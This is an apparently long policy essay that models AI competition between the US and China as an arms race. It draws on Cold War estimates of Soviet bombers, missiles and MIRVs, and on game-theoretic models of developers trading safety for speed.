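States have sometimes accepted such a position. In 1922 Japan agreed to a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet was strong enough to defend its home waters but too weak to beat the Americans far from them. In 1930 Japan asked for 70% of the American strength in heavy cruisers, and the Americans insisted on 60%. A Japanese spokesman said the difference would make an American attack possible, and Jervis notes that American naval officers agreed the lower ratio endangered Japan's supremacy in its own waters. The 1922 bargain depended on the width of the Pacific, which favoured whoever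 was defending. In AI, no comparable distance protects the defender, so it is hard to say what lag a government could safely accept.

Suppose both states start at level 10, and each wants a margin of 2 but overestimates the other's level by 1. Each believes its rival is at 11, so it builds to 13. It then believes the rival is at 14 and builds to 16, and after that to 19. Both levels rise by 3 each round, so neither state gets ahead.

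Overestimating a rival and wanting a margin over it each push both states upward. With perfect estimates, the two states would go to 12, 14 and 16. If they wanted only parity but still overestimated each other by 1, they would go to 11, 12 and 13, each believing that it was catching up. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of it are often wrong. A state may also insure twice against the same error if its intelligence agency raises an estimate to be safe and a minister then adds a margin on top.

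In a footnote, Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that comes close to describing this problem. It concerned whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Either Britain or Russia would gain by being the only one to build. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

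### When responses are only partial

States rarely match everything a rival does. A more general rule, similar to the arms-race theory of the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, is

x′ = ky + c.

Here y is the rival's current level and x′ is the level the state builds to next. The term k is the share of the rival's level that the state feels it must match, and c is everything it adds on top, including its margin, its allowance for error and whatever it would build for reasons of its own. The spiral above has k = 1 and c = 3.

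If both states follow this rule and k is below 1, they stop when x = kx + c, so both settle at x = c / (1 − k).

| Round | k = 1 | k = 0.9 | k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 | 16 | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 19 | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 40 | 23.0 | 14.5 |
| Settles at | Never | 30 | 15 |

Raising k from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the level at which the two states settle, and neither is ahead in either case. Jervis describes the same settling in words, for a world where defence has the advantage and each response is smaller than the step that provoked it. The value of k also depends on how well a state could survive a surprise. A state with room for error can wait to see what its rival does. Some Americans opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb because they thought the United States had that room. Someone who thinks, as Aschenbrenner does, that a lag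 of months could become permanent will want to match a rival's every step immediately.

The rule also determines how much capability a state must add to gain a lead. Suppose k is 0.8 and A alone raises its c by one unit. Once both states have finished responding, A is about 2.8 units higher and B about 2.2 units higher, so A has gained roughly 0.56 of a unit of lead. In general, A must add 1 / (1 − k) units of capability for each unit of lead it gains, which is five units when k is 0.8 and ten when k is 0.9. As k approaches 1, the required amount grows without limit.

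The newsvendor calculation should include this harm in o, the loss from each month of margin that turns out to be unnecessary. If the rival's reaction makes o five times as large, a ratio of 99:1 falls to about 20:1, and the illustrative margin shrinks from 9.3 months to 6.7. A rival's reaction is therefore a reason to want a smaller margin, but a reason to want none only if the reaction is nearly complete or falling behind is not much worse than having an unnecessary margin.

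### When one side has far more resources

So far the two states have had equal means. Now suppose that both respond in full, as in the first spiral, but B lacks the means to go above 15. Both reach 13 in the first round. In the second, A reaches 16 and B stops at 15. A then believes that B is at 16, builds to 18, and has no reason to go further. The two aims still conflict, but now only A gets its margin.

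This is probably the most realistic hope for a lasting American margin, because the United States has far more compute than China. But if smuggling and remote access have narrowed that advantage as much as Sullivan thinks, China could keep up for much longer.

B's limit can also move. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that a leader in AI often helps its followers advance, because knowledge leaks out through papers, products and researchers who change jobs. If B's limit is always three months behind A's latest achievement, A can keep a three-month lead but can't lengthen it by going faster. A can instead try to hold B's limit down with chip controls.

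When B is outspent, its fears may grow even as the richer state's shrink. Jervis warns that a state protected by superior power can use that safety as a base for exploiting others, so the others grow apprehensive and acquire more arms.

### A rival that would race anyway

This spiral assumes that both states mainly want to be safe. Political scientists contrast it with the deterrence model, in which the rival wants to expand and treats restraint as an opportunity. The usual example is the 1930s. Jervis says that British leaders, partly because of their views about how the First World War began, were predisposed to see Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with the existing order, but with Hitler in charge, he writes, it "helped destroy Europe".

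In the model, an expansionist B has a large c and a k of about zero, because it builds all it can for its own reasons. A can then widen its margin without prompting B to build more. If B tries harder when A slows down and gets discouraged when A is far ahead, k is negative, and A's margin grows by more than the effort A adds.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that Chinese and American goals for the world order are fundamentally at odds, and that Beijing is investing in its forces and planning an invasion of Taiwan to pursue its goals. They borrow the strategist Colin Gray's idea that technology races are about politics. On this view, the political conflict drives the race, so slowing down would not change the conflict.

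They may well be right about China's aims. But a government can want Taiwan and also fear American AI, and that fear would add to an effort its ambition had already made large. The deterrence model rescues the insurance argument only if China is already doing all it can, and hostility alone doesn't establish that. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they advise Washington to avoid provoking such a race. If they are right, China could still increase its effort.

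The size of a state's forces is an unreliable guide to its aims. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. His suspicion was justified, but Jervis warns that such inferences often go wrong because states underestimate how much they threaten others. A Chinese official who reads in the White House's AI plan that the United States is racing for "global dominance" could ask Chamberlain's question about the Americans.

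### Proving peaceful aims

Two states that want only security could stop a spiral if each could prove to the other that this is all it wants. Glaser and another political scientist, Andrew Kydd, have argued that states can often do this by taking steps that would require too much sacrifice from a would-be aggressor. Jervis describes ways to build trust, including relying on weapons that are useful mainly for defence, admitting inspectors, and dividing a large bargain into small exchanges so that neither side loses much if the other cheats.

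Restraint may reduce a state's lead by less than it seems. Suppose k is 0.8 and A lowers its c by one unit. If B responds, A ends up about 2.8 units lower and B about 2.2 units lower, so A loses just over half a unit of lead. If B doesn't respond, A drops by one unit and loses that full unit of lead. B's reaction gives A some evidence about which model fits B, and a state that is already some months ahead can lose that much of its lead to get it.

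In AI, however, many proposals for restraint would benefit whoever makes them. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg dismissed it as a way for a follower to delay the leader and obtain its technology. Amodei's proposed slowdown, with the chip controls left in place, would preserve the American lead. An ambitious government could have made either proposal without giving up much, so neither is much evidence of intentions.

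*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers more demanding assurances. States might guarantee that their AI work will not change the balance of power among the major states, or promise only that it won't threaten another state's sovereignty, in particular by undermining its nuclear deterrent. The narrower promise seems more useful here. If China were confident that its missiles would still deter an attack, it might accept trailing in AI by some months. Its desired margin would then be negative, so it would no longer conflict with an American lead of that length.

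### Have American and Chinese AI programmes reacted to each other?

A Chinese project that follows an American one may come from fear of a threat, from copying something that worked, or from a plan Beijing already had. Existing plans belong in c. Fear and copying both belong in k, because either makes Chinese effort rise with American progress, but only fear is evidence of a security dilemma.

The best evidence against a reaction comes from the chip industry. Anthropic points out that China launched its Made in China 2025 industrial strategy and a national investment fund for chips years before the United States imposed its current export controls. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that American chips would make a huge difference to China's AI, and who dismissed the worry that importing them would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. This suggests that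 China would be building a chip industry anyway. But it shows only that c is large, since a government that already has a plan can still speed it up in response to a rival.

The order of events is also less clear than Anthropic implies. GAO found that by 2001 American officials were already trying in practice to keep Chinese chipmaking two generations behind. Made in China 2025 came long after that, so it could have been partly a response to American controls. Nobody knows what Beijing would have spent without the newer controls, so nobody can measure its reaction to them.

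A rival can also achieve less despite trying harder. According to Anthropic, leading Chinese laboratories say scarce compute is one of their main constraints and blame export controls for it. The controls may therefore have widened the American lead even if they made the Chinese government more determined.

The Chinese reaction to Claude Mythos Preview is much easier to see. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote that his country was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. On 24 June 2026, about 11 weeks after Anthropic announced the model, the Chinese company 360 Security Technology said that it had developed a domestic answer to it. *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the company presented Mythos as a strategic capability that China could not go without. According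 to *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026), 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. Six days after 360's announcement, *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) reported that a new Chinese model rivalled Mythos at spotting vulnerabilities and that the US government was concerned. In less than three months, an American advance had alarmed people in China and the Chinese response had alarmed Washington.

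But 360 sells security products, and fear of an American model helps it sell them. Eleven weeks is also very little time to develop a rival to a frontier model from scratch, so the company had probably started earlier and then presented its work as an answer to Mythos.

A September article by Chen Yixin, who runs China's Ministry of State Security, is better evidence that the alarm was real. Writing in the journal of China's internet regulator, he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen warned of serious risks to China's critical infrastructure but did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Like any worst-case planner, he was worrying about what a rival could do. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes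 the United States and Britain, had warned in June that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months.

Chen's article is weaker evidence of a race. The first of the six AI risks he listed was to the Communist Party's political security, from people who use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. A day after the article came out, the regulator released a new version of its AI governance framework, which treats loss of control as a core risk. The framework is only guidance, but it suggests that Beijing's response to more powerful AI includes some caution as well as competition.

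American programmes that changed because of a Chinese model are harder to find. President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, on 21 January 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 about a day earlier, and Nvidia's shares fell six days after the announcement, so Stargate can't have been a response to that shock. Trump had also revoked President Biden's safety-reporting rules as one of his first acts in office. In May, Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and spare American developers European-style regulation, though he might have opposed such regulation anyway.

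Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of a race could be self-fulfilling, because each country's investment looks aggressive to the other and seems to confirm that the race is real. But their clearest examples are of companies learning from each other. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Meta then reportedly set up war rooms to work out how DeepSeek had done it. As in a spiral, each company's progress helped the next one advance, though none of them feared an attack.

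The timing is as much a problem for the Kimi K3 example. When Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, Seth was already reporting that Congress was preparing further limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, and that the White House had launched an initiative with AI companies on software vulnerabilities. Washington was therefore reacting to a shrinking lead before K3 appeared to shrink it further. Within a week of the release, the American and British testing centres published their assessment of K3, which reduces uncertainty without threatening anyone. The White House's August strategy set a lower goal for AI than the June memorandum had, although officials had presumably drafted much of the strategy before July.

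American laboratories also compete more closely with one another than with Chinese laboratories. Arbel and Tokson note that laboratories change places on the leaderboards every month, and a company in that position has to hurry no matter what a Chinese rival several months behind it is doing. The American c is therefore large. If Washington stopped seeking a margin, American models would probably keep improving quickly, and Beijing might not notice the difference.

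China's most important reaction for the insurance argument may be a turn towards secrecy. In July, *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance about locking down access to their models, mirroring American restrictions. A month later, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described China as championing open AI abroad while privately fearing a closed American model it could not access. If China closes its best models, American analysts will have to allow for larger errors. In the arithmetic above, if each side's allowance for error rises from 1 to 2, c rises from 3 to 4. With k at 0.8, both states then settle at 20 instead of 15, even though neither has decided that it wants a bigger lead.

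## What worst-case estimates did in the Cold War

For about forty years American analysts estimated the military strength of the Soviet Union, which hid its weapons, and historians can now check many of those estimates against what it built. Raymond Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's work on Soviet forces, that the analysts worked out both a most likely estimate and a worst case. It was for policymakers to decide which of the two to prepare for, but nobody asked the question directly, and analysts sometimes answered it for them by leaning towards the most plausible worst case. They thought this was prudent, because an underestimate could end in disaster and defeat while an overestimate would "only bring over insurance".

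Garthoff's main criticism of worst-case estimates is that analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed. Those plans depended partly on what the United States did, so a high estimate that led to a bigger American force could help create the threat it described. Garthoff thinks analysts missed this partly because they saw Soviet aims as mainly offensive. In terms of the newsvendor formula, they counted only the money wasted on an unnecessary margin and left out the Soviet reaction to it.

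In their early worst-case estimates, between 1946 and 1952, analysts usually predicted that the Soviet Union would have a dangerous attack force within a year and a half to two years, and they kept postponing the date as time passed. In August 1950 a CIA memorandum credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs that it could use against the United States, when it had no stockpile of ready weapons.

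### Bombers and missiles that never came

Between 1955 and 1957, American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers able to reach the United States. It never fielded more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as refueling tankers. Analysts had little information about Soviet factories and misjudged what Soviet generals thought they needed. The projections caused a public outcry over a "bomber gap", which the CIA had discredited by 1958 using U-2 spy plane photographs of the factories.

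By then people were worrying about a "missile gap" instead. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States in about half an hour. Until early 1957, analysts expected the first usable Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Then the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. Analysts brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959, which Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction". In December 1957 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, when it actually had four.

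Some of the evidence supported opposite conclusions. Soviet ICBM tests stopped for a long time in 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence thought that the Soviets had finished testing and were already deploying missiles. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought that the missile had problems, and they were right. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviets had deployed only a handful of these bulky missiles and were waiting for a better one. In June of that year, the Air Force still estimated that the Soviets would have up to 1,450 ICBMs by mid-1966, a level they reached only in 1971.

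The Air Force operated America's bombers and land-based missiles, so it stood to gain from a large Soviet threat. Garthoff judges that the CIA was the agency least swayed by such interests. Politicians did not always know that the agencies disagreed. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force and the CIA had produced different estimates of the nuclear balance. He learned of them only after the 1960 election campaign, in which the missile gap had been a prominent issue.

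### Building against the higher case

By September 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 656 missiles on 41 Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. McNamara gave these figures in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), along with the rule he had planned by: "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". In 1961 the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs but could have built many more. McNamara had no evidence that it planned to, but he could not rule it out, so he built up the Minuteman and Polaris forces as insurance. He conceded that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal with better information about Soviet plans. He also thought the Soviet build-up of the later 1960s was partly a reaction to the American one.

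McNamara came close to admitting here that he had planned for too large a margin, though he still thought the rule was right. The same habit appears throughout his planning papers. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* about missile defence, he noted that the Soviet Union was deploying ICBMs faster than the previous year's intelligence estimate had forecast, but no faster than in the "higher than expected" case on which he had based the American programme. In this case the estimate was too low, but the margin in his plan already covered the error.

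A government can sometimes hedge against a threat without building the weapon. A Pentagon budget paper, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, proposed developing "penetration aids", devices that help warheads get past defences, in case the Soviet Union learned to shoot down American warheads. They would be deployed only if needed, on the grounds that intelligence would give enough warning of a Soviet system to do so in time. The Air Force and Polaris parts of this work would cost about $115 million in the 1967 budget year. This kind of hedge is cheap and gives the rival less to react to, but it works only if the warning comes early enough.

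Unlike the analysts, McNamara took Soviet reactions into account. In another *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he wrote that American planning should allow for the Soviet wish for a protected force that could retaliate. He made the point publicly in the 1967 speech, which the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) summarizes. If the United States built a heavy anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, he said, the Soviets would be strongly motivated to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. He called this the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon". Gwertzman (1967), in *U.S. to Build Missile Defense But Still Wants Arms Controls*, reported that the heavy system would cost about $40 billion and that McNamara thought it would achieve little, because an attacker could defeat any such defence by sending more warheads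 or dummies than the defender had missiles to stop them.

McNamara had tried the argument on the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit that June. The National Security Archive's *strategic stability during middle cold war* (2021) quotes McNamara that month on the "insane road" both countries were following. Kosygin was unmoved and replied that there was nothing provocative about the Soviet missile defence, making the same mistake that Acheson had made about NATO.

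Yet McNamara gave the speech to announce an American missile defence, a "thin" one that would cost $5 billion and was meant to stop a small Chinese attack. *The Wrong Race*, a newspaper editorial of the time, quoted his warning that "pressures will develop to expand it" into a heavy system aimed at the Soviet Union. Less than two years later, the Nixon administration cancelled the plan to protect cities and proposed using much the same technology to protect Minuteman silos from a Soviet attack.

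### When the estimates were too low

During the 1960s, by contrast, the intelligence agencies underestimated the Soviet missile force. In October 1963 they forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBMs by 1969, but the actual number was 858. A year later they gave the same range for mid-1970, when there were 1,371. They had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack and that a few hundred would do. But the United States was building more than 1,000, also mainly for deterrence. Garthoff finds it hard to understand why analysts did not expect the Soviet Union to want as many.

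| Forecast made | Forecast of | Number forecast | What the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–57 | Medium jet bombers by 1958 | About 700 | More than twice as many by 1960 |
| 1955–57 | Heavy bombers | 700–800 | At most 150, plus 50 tankers |
| December 1957 | ICBMs by mid-1961 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Shorter-range missile launchers by mid-1961 | 250 | 709 at the peak, in 1964 |
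| June 1961 (Air Force) | ICBMs by mid-1966 | Up to 1,450 | As many only in 1971 |
| October 1963 | ICBMs by mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | ICBMs by mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |

The figures, all from Garthoff, show that in the 1950s analysts overestimated the weapons that could reach America and underestimated those that could reach only Europe and Asia. They thought of the second group as "peripheral", though Soviet leaders, with American bases near their borders, did not. Because the errors ran in both directions, a planner couldn't have corrected them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. A general allowance for error would have raised a bomber forecast that was already about five times too high, and might still not have covered the shorter-range missiles.

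In the 1960s, once the United States had satellites, it counted existing Soviet ICBMs accurately and forecast their number well for the next year or two. Its forecasts for five or six years ahead were much too low, because Soviet leaders had not yet made many of the decisions that would determine the number. Chinese AI is hard to forecast for the same reason.

The forecasts of the most pessimistic agency, the Air Force, were not a reliable upper limit either. In 1964 it dissented from the official ICBM forecast and predicted 600 to 900 Soviet missiles for mid-1970. A planner who took 900 as the worst plausible case would have underestimated the actual number by about a third.

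No disaster followed. Supporters of safety margins can argue that the United States could withstand the surprise because McNamara had already built so much. Critics can reply that a few hundred Soviet missiles more or less made no difference to deterrence. The agencies nevertheless became more fearful after their mistake, and in the 1970s they went back to overestimating.

### The missile defence that wasn't there

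The clearest case of a hedge that later threatened the country that made it is the MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle. A MIRVed missile carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. The Pentagon justified MIRVs largely as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. As a further hedge, the Pentagon sped up work on Poseidon, a new submarine missile, in case the Soviets deployed a full-scale defence and put MIRVs on their own large missiles.

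George Kistiakowsky, who had been President Eisenhower's science adviser, described how some American officials came to fear Soviet missile defences in The New York Review of Books, while the Senate was preparing to debate SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. American spy planes had found a large radar at a Soviet test centre in Central Asia. In the early 1960s the Soviets started building work near Leningrad, which they later abandoned. In 1964 they paraded a huge canister through Moscow and said it held an interceptor missile. Then a network of sites known as the Tallinn system spread across the country. CIA experts gradually concluded that it was meant to shoot down aircraft, but the Defense Intelligence Agency and most of the Pentagon insisted that it could stop missiles. Soviet leaders encouraged the fear, and in 1961 Nikita Khrushchev had boasted of interceptors that could "hit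 a fly in outer space".

The Soviet Union did build a small antimissile system around Moscow, but Kistiakowsky says that it had slowed the work by 1967 and that the system never became effective. Garthoff reports that American estimates in the late 1960s had allowed for as many as 7,000 Soviet interceptor launchers. The 1972 ABM Treaty and a later protocol limited each country to one site with 100 launchers.

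The Pentagon authorised the development of MIRVs in 1964, began flight tests in August 1968 and deployed the first MIRVed Minuteman missiles in June 1970. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty removed the main official reason for them, but the United States kept adding them and would not accept a limit on the number of warheads. MIRVs had also turned out to be useful for destroying Soviet missiles in their silos, as John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, had suggested to a Senate committee in 1968.

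Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. Firing everything would destroy at most 500 of the other side's missiles and leave the attacker with none. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can aim two warheads at each of the 1,000 silos with only 200 missiles and have 800 left. Each side then has a reason to fire first in a crisis and to fear that the other will.

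Soviet designers began work on ICBMs with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) in 1969 and 1970, soon after the United States flight-tested its own, and the Soviet Union deployed the first in 1974. These dates come from *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), which draws on a Soviet official's papers. By 1979 the Soviet Union had almost 500 of these missiles, carrying more than 3,000 warheads. Americans began to argue that 210 Soviet missiles could in theory destroy about 90% of America's ICBMs, and that a "window of vulnerability" would open in the early 1980s.

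The new Soviet missiles did endanger American silos, but much less than people feared. The threat depended on their accuracy, which analysts measure as the radius of the circle in which half the warheads land. American intelligence put it at 220 to 280 metres for the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s, but Soviet test records show 350 to 400 metres. A radius of 400 metres instead of 250 means that the warheads scatter over an area about two and a half times as large. Podvig calculates that American intelligence credited the Soviet force with a power to destroy silos that it had barely reached ten years later, in 1991. Even then, American submarines and bombers could have retaliated. The fear still helped win support for two new American missiles, the MX and Trident II.

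In 1976 CIA director George Bush let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, review the same intelligence as the official analysts. The panel pushed hard for higher estimates. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. It also worried that the Soviets were finding a new way to detect submarines. Nobody had any evidence of this, but Team B found the lack of evidence ominous, so finding nothing could not reassure it. Garthoff, who plainly disliked the exercise, judges that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong.

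Kistiakowsky's account also needs checking, because he was defending an arms treaty against people he called alarmists and had argued against missile defence inside the government. He claimed that the Soviet threat had hardly ever exceeded the worst-case estimate. Garthoff's figures for the 1960s contradict this, and Kistiakowsky admitted in the same article that American intelligence had significantly underestimated Soviet construction of more than 250 silos a year from 1967 to 1969. He guessed that the Soviet retreat in the Cuban missile crisis had led to this construction, and that the growing number of American warheads then played a part. His article is good evidence of how officials used the Soviet missile defence to argue for MIRVs, but weaker evidence on whether the United States would otherwise have gone without them, since a weapon that multiplies warheads so cheaply had other attractions.

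### Did the Soviet Union react?

In 1979 Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defense, told Congress that Soviet spending had shown no response to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) make the fullest case for this view in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, a study for a think tank, the National Institute for Public Policy. They accept that the two countries influenced each other, but reject the idea that American programmes drove the race and that American restraint would have ended it. They report finding no evidence that the Soviets would have answered restraint with restraint.

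Some examples suggest that holding back made things worse. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official under President Reagan, said that when McNamara stopped at 1,000 Minuteman silos, he gave the Soviets a fixed number of targets to design their force around. Franklin Miller, another former official, pointed out that the United States later took the extra warheads off its ICBMs and Moscow did not do the same. In other cases, firmness seemed to work. After the Soviet Union aimed its new SS-20 missiles at Europe, the United States deployed its own missiles there, and the two sides then signed a treaty that eliminated both.

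The treaty on missiles in Europe is probably their best example, because a real reduction followed the American build-up. But by then the Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to wind down the arms race in general. The Minuteman example is less convincing. Garthoff explains that the United States stopped adding missiles and bombers in 1967 because putting more warheads on each missile was a more effective way to stay ahead. In 1980 it still had 9,200 warheads on its long-range forces to the Soviet Union's 6,000, so a Soviet planner who counted warheads would have seen no restraint to copy.

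Brown was also relying on figures that the CIA later revised. At the time, the agency estimated that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 to 5% a year. In 1982 its analysts concluded that growth since 1976 had averaged only about 2%, and that spending on weapons had hardly grown. Brown was right that the Soviet Union had not cut back, since it was still producing a great many weapons every year. But it was continuing at a steady pace, not speeding up as many people in Washington believed.

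Trachtenberg and colleagues quote a 1995 Pentagon-funded study which found that the Soviet build-up in numbers came mainly from a vast arms industry that needed continuous production. A steady pace fits that explanation. In the arms-race rule x′ = ky + c, it corresponds to a large c, which American restraint would not have reduced. They also quote an official Pentagon history from 1981, which denied that either country had built its forces only in direct reaction to the other. It warned just as firmly against explaining everything by "inexorable Soviet designs", and found "complex patterns of mutual influence".

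The weapons counts can support either side. The United States added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers between 1963 and 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 in the next five years. This looks like a response to the American build-up, and McNamara took it partly as one. But Soviet leaders may also have been catching up after their humiliation over Cuba, or their factories may have been unable to stop producing weapons. The interviews in the 2021 study don't settle the question, because many of the former officials had helped to run or defend the American programmes and had little reason to conclude that they had provoked the Soviet Union.

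Nobody can know how the Soviet Union would have responded to real restraint over MIRVs. In 1969, before either country had deployed them, one American agency proposed a moratorium on testing, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly refused. The nearest comparison is missile defence, where both countries accepted a limit by treaty and the Soviet Union never built the huge system that some Americans had feared. But that restraint was mutual, so it doesn't refute Brown, who was talking about one side cutting by itself.

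The same 1995 study found that the Soviets did respond to American advances in technology, and the dates of the MIRV programmes are consistent with that. Brown's remark therefore describes the number of missiles the Soviet Union built fairly well, but not the kinds. A lead in AI consists almost entirely of better technology, so even the evidence cited by critics of the action-reaction account gives a reason to expect China to respond.

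### From missiles to models

In the 1970s, American intelligence knew how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had but misjudged their accuracy. Analysts face the same two problems with AI. They can count data centres from the air, roughly as they counted silos, but they can't tell from a photograph how capable a model is. The Soviet Union never gave the United States a missile to test, whereas CAISI can test released Chinese models itself, so estimates of those models should be much better than Cold War estimates of missile accuracy. Estimates of models that a laboratory doesn't release may be worse than the Cold War estimates.

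After Sputnik, analysts abandoned a forecast that had been nearly right, and people overreacted to DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in much the same way. If Chinese companies stop publishing their models, analysts could easily repeat Team B's mistake by treating the lack of any sign of a secret model as proof that the companies are hiding one well.

The Cold War analogy is weakest on timing. Silos took years to build and satellites could observe the work, so McNamara could develop a countermeasure and wait to see whether he needed it. A new AI model can appear without warning, and an attacker could use it the same day. This strengthens the case for having some margin in advance. It also makes the Cold War a poor guide to the harm a surprise could cause, since the missiles in the Soviet silos that analysts failed to predict in the 1960s were never used in an attack.

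But rivals can also copy AI capabilities faster than they copied Cold War weapons. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVs four years after the United States did, while DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. If the United States builds a capability because it wrongly assumes China has it, it may have to defend against a Chinese version within a year.

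## What a lead does to the care developers take

Aschenbrenner argued that developers with a "healthy lead" would have room to slow down, and he expected this to make AI safer. If he was right, the added safety would offset some of the drawbacks of seeking a lead as insurance. Game theorists have modelled AI races for more than a decade, and their results support him only under certain conditions.

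### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

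A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives the laggard a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will therefore hold back as long as

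s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ / e.

In equilibrium the leader chooses s = Δ / e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. If it were any more careful, the laggard would gamble and overtake it.

If complete safety takes a year of extra work, a six-month lead is Δ = 0.5. At maximum enmity, the leader then chooses s = 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. A three-month lead leaves a 75% chance, and it takes a 12-month lead to remove the risk. Halving the enmity to 0.5 has the same effect in this model as doubling the lead, so a six-month lead would then be enough for complete safety.

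This model is the best formal support for the idea that the benefits of a lead make up for the risks of gaining it. However, it assigns each team its capability at the start, so it shows the benefit of having a lead but leaves out the risks of racing to get one.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and his colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill usually decides the race, and a low µ means that cutting corners often does. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

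| µ | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams don't even know their own capability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them. The US government can ask American laboratories how capable they are, so the last two columns are more relevant to it. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a careless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When teams know both capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close, even if both are strong.

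If µ is 2 and enmity is 1, a state with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of s = 0.75 when it knows nothing about its rival. If it learns that the rival is at 1.4, it cuts its safety to 0.1, and if it learns that the rival is at 0.2, it can choose complete safety. Not knowing about its rival therefore makes the state more careful in a close race and less careful when it is far ahead.

Better intelligence about a rival's progress would reduce the margin a state needs, but it could also reveal a near tie and lead both sides to drop their precautions.

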